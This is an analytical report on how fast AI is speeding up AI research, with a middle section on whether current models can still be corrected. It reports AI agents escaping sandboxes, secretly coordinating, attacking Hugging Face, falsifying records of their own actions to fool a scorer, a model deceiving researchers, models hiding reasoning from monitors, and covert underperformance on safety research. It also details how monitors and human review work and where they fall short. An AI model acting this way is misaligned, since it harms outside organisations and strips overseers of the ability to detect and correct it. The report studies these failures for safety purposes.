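| METR's overall judgement, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which allows only for error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate also depends on the analyst's assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

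METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the pooled figure is probably the less reliable one. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look bigger.

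Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and made it untenable to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. An observer who saw only the public models could still argue this, so outsiders who follow only public releases will tend to notice an acceleration late.

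### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also speed up by hiring people, buying chips or finding a productive new line of research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount of compute used.

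METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how AI was affecting the pace of their research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

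So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". That fits the experiments on open-ended research, in which agents did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to pursue.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

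This weakens some of METR's conclusions more than others. Outsiders can compare the benchmark trend with the scores of public models, but they have almost no way to check the 80% figure. A third conclusion matters a great deal for the window. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises it as METR finding no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

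METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The 80% is therefore an expert guess based on good but ambiguous data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds.

METR also had potential conflicts of interest. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

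The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less precise about the speed-up from AI than the private version. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

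METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

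In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met its threshold. This reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months that were slow for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Either way, the company seems to have been close to the threshold in July, and the public learned this in November.

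### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She used the published result to estimate the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Her estimate is about ten, which she reaches in three steps, each with its own assumption.

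**Step 1. From capability to software.** Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so for capability growth to double, software efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast as before. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. In general, if software supplied a share s, it must speed up by a factor of (1 + s)/s. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3, because METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's part in it are both uncertain.

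**Step 2: from software to labour.** Research takes both labour and compute to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two inputs count equally and that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute (σ = 1 in the growth models). Research output then rises with the square root of labour if compute is fixed, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

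Step 3 covers the period from the start of the acceleration to today. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and human staff numbers are growing at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra judges that after several months the necessary uplift has risen to around ten.

Suppose, for example, research input used to double every year, which was just enough to keep software progress steady as ideas got harder to find. If progress runs at twice that pace, researchers use up two years' worth of ideas in one, so input has to quadruple each year. Hiring and new chips still only double it, so AI has to supply the other doubling. Because output rises with the square root of labour, the labour uplift from AI has to quadruple each year. An uplift that starts at four reaches ten after about eight months.

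On the same numbers, the true speedup is probably nearer the bottom of Cotra's range than the top. If software progress were three times as fast, the labour uplift would start at nine times and pass 36 times after six months, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. Kaplan's account also supports a lower figure. If algorithms supplied 80% of past growth, software progress has to be only 2.25 times as fast, which takes about five times the labour at the start.

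Her estimate depends most on the assumption that labour and compute count equally. With equal weights, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires a starting uplift of about 6. The required uplift falls below 4 if labour has 70% of the weight, and rises to 21 if labour has 30%. Nobody knows the true weights, and they may differ between kinds of AI research.

A tenfold uplift, as Cotra uses the term, would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an uplift however many people it hired.

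### What the speed-up implies about compute bottlenecks

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that if AI labour really has doubled the pace of progress, this rules out growth models in which compute is a strict bottleneck. Economists who hold that view would expect extra labour to make little difference while chips arrive at the same rate as before. Bottlenecks could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible, and some algorithms may only be discoverable with bigger training runs.

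Davidson also thinks that part of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, for example because of gains from reinforcement learning. This explanation is worrying even if AI is doing little of the research. If the same research effort now yields more progress, the returns to software research are higher than forecasters thought, and high returns leave alignment research with less time and less AI labour.

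Overall, Davidson made only a moderate update towards an explosion that feeds on itself, and thinks the question could still go either way.

### Code output as a check on the labour uplift

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, asked how much extra research that represents (Kwa, 2026).

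Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI has not helped with the other half. If code and everything else count equally, total output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8. Kwa found that this hardly changes if one alters how well extra code can replace other work:

- If it replaces other work badly, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would have freed a great deal of time for thinking and running experiments. The uplift is 2.75 or a little less.
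- If it replaces other work very well, researchers will be coding nearly all the time, and AI need only have made coding about four times as fast. The uplift is then about 3.

The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.8 and also allows for AI helping less with important code than with trivial code, which lowers the uplift to about two. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching their agents work. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

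Progress on benchmarks had already picked up in October 2025, and the code figures fit METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. Code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and then 8 times. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those weights and Kwa's simplest formula, coding help would have made Anthropic's research only about 1.3 times as fast in late 2025 and about 1.8 times as fast by the following spring.

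Kwa's uplift figure of 2.5 for the spring is far below Cotra's figure of ten for the autumn. Some of the gap may be real growth, because Anthropic's newer models are better and code output was still climbing quickly. But under Kwa's formula, code output would have to rise a hundredfold for coding alone to give a tenfold uplift. If Cotra is right, AI must also be helping a lot with other work. For example, a twentyfold rise in code output and a fivefold gain on everything else would be enough. Anthropic could help test this by publishing staff time records.

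### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Cotra noticed that her estimate was close to what Anthropic's staff reported. Employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. Their average answer in October was a roughly twelvefold gain in speed on their own tasks from Anthropic's strongest internal model. METR considered these polls very loose evidence, so the match is only weak support for Cotra's estimate.

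Earlier surveys had similar problems. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent on their answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized a survey in it for having a small sample, framing the question poorly, and counting one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

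People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, which is no longer true of anyone at Anthropic, so their slowdown does not suggest that today's gains are imaginary. Their misjudgment is still a reason not to take the twelvefold figure at face value.

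METR (2026) tries to separate speed from value in its surveys. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more useful work a person gets done. Someone who uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour may be twenty times faster at charts, but might have needed only two. A company that wants to know how fast its research is moving should ask about value.

### Time horizons and revenue

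METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, cover public models from several companies, so they depend less on one company's choices. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours. The model usually finishes such a task much sooner than the person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the person in the comparison is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project.

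*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold at the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used. Doublings now come only about 1.2 times as often, a much smaller acceleration than in Anthropic's index. The two measures don't contradict each other, because they use different tasks and Anthropic's includes unreleased models. But the public evidence alone gives reason to doubt that the pace of progress across the field has doubled.

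Success on tasks with a clear answer may also overstate how useful a model is, since benchmark progress can double without doubling progress on real projects. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This finding dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Revenue is another possible measure, since customers pay for what they find useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration could have come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold.

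Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and triples every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The revenue figures would be evidence of faster AI progress only if Anthropic kept up its old growth rate after becoming the larger company, which is hard for any business.

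### Whether alignment research has sped up as much

All these measurements concern capability, and alignment research reduces its lag only if it has sped up by more than capability research has.

No published measurement settles this, but the methods above give a rough idea. Take Kwa's formula with eight times as much code, and Greenblatt's weights for capability research. Alignment experiments usually need less compute, so suppose that labour has a weight of 0.8 there. Suppose too that people doing conceptual work spent a quarter of their time coding instead of half. These inputs are guesses:

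| Kind of research | Labour uplift | Weight of labour | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 2.8 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Alignment experiments | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Conceptual alignment research | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

On these guesses, alignment experiments speed up about 1.3 times as much as capability research, which is less than the 1.6 times that alignment needed to finish first in the earlier example of a lag. Conceptual alignment work speeds up even less. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding, which is clearly too pessimistic by now, and that extra alignment experiments are as trustworthy as the old ones, which may be too optimistic.

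METR's November tests give more direct evidence about the conceptual part. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers would especially like to automate both skills. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that the gains in its own work were mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

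The share of resources that goes to alignment is even harder to find out. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. For OpenAI, the public has only the 20% pledge of 2023 and anonymous accounts that little of it was delivered. Outsiders therefore do not know how much the two companies with the most explicit plans to automate alignment research are spending on it.

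When people did nearly all AI research, headcount was a fair guide to a company's priorities, and outsiders could estimate it from publications and job listings. Headcount becomes a worse guide as AI does more of the research, because the size of an AI workforce depends on how many chips a company assigns to it. A company could therefore double its safety staff and still reduce the safety share of its research labour.

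Companies could publish the missing numbers without giving away their algorithms. The most useful would be the share of research compute that goes to safety, counting the chips that run AI researchers. Companies could also publish how long comparable alignment projects took before and after staff had strong AI agents. Faster research is worth little if the results are wrong, so companies should have independent teams repeat a sample of their AI-assisted alignment results and publish how many held up. Repeating results would be expensive, but it would provide the error rate that Bowkis and colleagues lacked when they warned about hidden mistakes.

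## Evidence on how reliably current models can be corrected

Faster AI research shortens the time until AI systems become too capable to correct, but nobody has measured how much more capable they can get before then. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI accidentally gave capable models a real chance to escape their overseers. Outside investigators later examined the records. Weaker evidence includes accounts from anonymous staff and companies' estimates of the risk from their own models.

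### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents got around the isolation, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had not planned to release.

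Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Where they explained why, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

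OpenAI blamed the incident on four behaviours: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Complicated cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI measured this only after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it learned.

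The dates show where correction failed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, security staff rebuild the affected system, and agents get around the new restrictions the same day it is ready |
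| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it starts stopping the runs and connects them to the attack |

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, locked away the model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. Detection was weaker. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

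In July, OpenAI could shut its agents down but could not reliably monitor them, so they were not correctable in that setting. The failure had a lot to do with how the company was organised, and better communication between teams might have stopped the same model weeks earlier. The capability level beyond which AI can't be corrected therefore depends on the developer as well as the model, and it is lower for a careless company.

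In a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That is plausible, because these agents left a great deal of evidence by writing openly about what they were doing, and Wijk and colleagues saw little effort to disguise that reasoning. A more capable model that had learned to write less, or to write something misleading, would be harder to catch.

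### Faults that Anthropic already knew about

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The cases are therefore less alarming than an attack that a model knew was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan left out some transcripts and so missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. The search found no other case as severe. This is reassuring, though it relies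 on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults: the models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models but had not managed to remove them. This is stronger evidence against the plan than a new fault would be. After the incidents, Anthropic announced further changes to its alignment and security work.

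### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help.

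OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that developers can sometimes fix such failures fairly quickly. This is some of the best evidence that correction still works on frontier models, because the tests detected a problem, the company acted at a commercial cost, and the next model passed.

How reassuring the new model's results are depends on why it passed. OpenAI may have trained the deception out of it, or the training may have taught it to behave well only in situations the tests cover, in which case the deception could reappear elsewhere. The second explanation is a serious possibility because alignment tests have failed to identify a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned.

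Cancelling a release also does nothing about use inside the company. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never public.

### Monitoring and the people behind it

Companies mostly use AI to monitor their internal agents, and people review a small sample of what the AI flags. METR has tried to defeat the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that defeating Anthropic's monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI monitors most but not all of the settings where it deploys its frontier models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it was using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning.

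Pistillo and colleagues also worked out that people see roughly one in a million of the agents' transcripts, or fewer. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, which comes to about 100,000 a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of those. This need not be a problem if the monitors are good and pass on the right 50. But an AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively tested the steps that summarise the flags and send some of them to people.

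The speed of correction matters too. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This was far faster than the eleven days between the agents' escape on 8 July and the alert on 19 July, though the two incidents may not be comparable. But two and a half hours is still long enough for an agent to take thousands of actions.

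A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and they kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. A company would move more staff to the job, but nobody outside the company knows how many qualified people it could find.

An AI that deliberately did alignment research badly would damage the plan more than a security breach, and it could do so without escaping or breaking any security rule. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR studied agents at four companies in February and March and concluded that they could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves but could not have made them very robust. The study did not cover indirect undermining, such as an agent quietly doing poor safety work. OpenAI has since published an incident report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks,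 so the possibility is no longer only theoretical.

### Doubts among staff

Outsiders cannot test the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so accounts from staff are one of the few sources on them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

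The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the monitors. If that is right, these models differ from the agents in the Hugging Face attack in a way that makes detection harder. The sources' account also fits Pachocki's statement that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

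The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. When a model escapes a test, the containment may also have been weak, as it was in the July tests. So the account is better evidence that well-placed staff are worried than that any particular model cannot be corrected. But these staff have seen models that outsiders have not, and the companies' public actions are consistent with what the staff said.

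### The companies' own estimates of risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The rating in February was "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The new report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at low, but with less confidence, because its models now score near the top of the company's best tests. It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse.

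Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its low risk rating therefore relies heavily on the models being fairly well behaved and not very good at acting covertly, and either could change as they improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale", and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

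METR had unusual access to internal data when it agreed with the low rating for automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives less independent support because it relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Reviewers with only that report can find errors in its reasoning but cannot check the facts behind it.

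The low rating is compatible with the staff's worries. The rating describes models from July, while the staff were talking in November about newer ones. Anthropic was also rating the chance of a catastrophe, which is less likely than a failure of correction.

### Conditions for relying on AI judgement

Companies could make the upper limit less dangerous by stating what conditions must be met before they stop checking AI research themselves. Pistillo and colleagues found few such commitments. Senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model, but it is unclear which of these the companies would refuse to delegate to AI, however capable it became. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

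OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they are not ready to hand AI research and development over to AI completely. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned AI that fully improves itself. But AI is gradually taking on more of the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general request while people supervised and approved the result.

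Requiring human approval for important decisions may protect less than it seems to. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, a person who approves whatever the AI recommends has in effect handed over the decision. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing for this by mixing bad proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones people reject.

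### Why fixed failures do not locate the limit

Correction worked with GPT-6.1 Astra. People found a fault, held the model back and later released one that passed. Correction also worked in the Hugging Face attack, but late. Outsiders can't tell from either case how capable a model would have to be before correction stopped working, because they only learn about the failures that somebody caught.

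Suppose a company finds and fixes 20 serious faults in a year. If its checks catch 80% of such faults, there were 25 and it missed five, but if they catch 20%, there were 100 and it missed 80. The company would publish the same 20 incident reports either way. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, since it could mean that models are behaving worse or that monitoring has improved.

Companies could estimate what share of faults they catch by planting some themselves. American airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Outside testers have tried it on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. Even a good result would apply only to current models and to faults that people can think of. If the share caught fell slowly from one generation of models to the next, a company would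 have some warning that it was nearing the limit of what it could catch, but if it fell sharply in a single generation, the first sign might be a failure that people could not undo. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which leaves less time between generations to run the tests.

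## Forecasts of the time remaining

Forecasters mostly date capability milestones, and rarely the point at which people lose the ability to correct AI. The gap between two of those milestones, SAR and TED-AI, is the closest available estimate of how long AI can help with alignment while people can still correct it. The estimate is rough because AI can help with alignment before it reaches SAR, and could evade its overseers before it reaches TED-AI, since that would not require matching top experts at everything.

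### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI progress as a feedback loop. Each AI has a level of *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train it with the efficiency of its software. That level determines how much coding the AI can do and how good its research taste is. These abilities, together with human researchers and chips, determine how fast software improves, and better software raises effective compute. Since August 2026 the simulation has included training runs, so a software improvement counts only once developers have trained a model with it. This made the predicted takeoffs somewhat slower.

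The hardest input to set is the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The group originally set it by guessing the METR time horizon such an AI would have, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

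A simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC would make engineers 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so his guesses imply that AC arrives in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting value. If AI already made engineers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same calculation would give September 2027. If AI made them only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the calculation would give spring 2030.

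Kokotajlo got similar dates for AC from revenue, uplift and time horizons, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its researchers might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

### How the dates moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group later pushed its dates back. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had taken a more cautious view, the group drifted towards FutureSearch's position during 2025. The model the group released that December put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research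 less before that point.

In 2026 the dates moved back. These are the authors' median dates for AC, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | None | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | None | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range was June 2027 to October 2070.

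Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed their forecast in April mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that cut alone brings AC about six months closer.

The group also checks its dates by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August they put the figure at 70 to 90%.

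### The November update

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again. All of them now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters also think that companies are not on track to align a SAR.

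They calculated that METR's findings imply AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up progress that much until about April 2027, five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The update uses several methods to date SAR:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
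| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | Each point on a capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks that AI handles keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
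| Labour uplift reported by staff | Uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress feeds on itself without new chips | During 2027 |

The February date is the earliest partly because the filtered simulations start from a high level of research taste. In a typical one, AI already matches the median human researcher's taste in September 2026. Central guesses for how fast AI's taste improves range from 2.3 to 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the best researchers are about three standard deviations above the median, AI would need 12 to 16 months to match them at the 2025 pace, or six to eight months at twice that pace. The faster pace points to spring 2027, and further automation would bring the date forward.

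When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, SAR came later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in these runs than in the others. The February date is therefore sensitive to one more data point. It also comes from the rarest few per cent of simulations, in a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong.

Someone who still trusted the old model would have changed their estimate much less. If METR's findings were four times as likely under a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, a 4% prior chance of such a speed-up would rise only to about 14%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model had been wrong. That is reasonable after such a large miss, but it weakens the case for relying on the same model's filtered output.

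The forecasters do not know why the model was wrong. They considered both bad input values and faults in its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the AC milestone. This fits the model's history, because the December 2025 version gave later dates partly because it included little acceleration before coding was fully automated. If nearly automated coding already speeds up research a lot, that change was a mistake.

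Many of the November revisions rest on METR's heavily redacted report, which Lifland and colleagues called their single biggest source. Several of their other methods also use data from Anthropic, so agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that the group itself distinguished between two kinds of figure. Published curves support the finding that benchmark scores now rise about 1.9 times as fast as before. There is much less public evidence for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or for the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that follows from it. If AI's share were 40%, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.4-fold.

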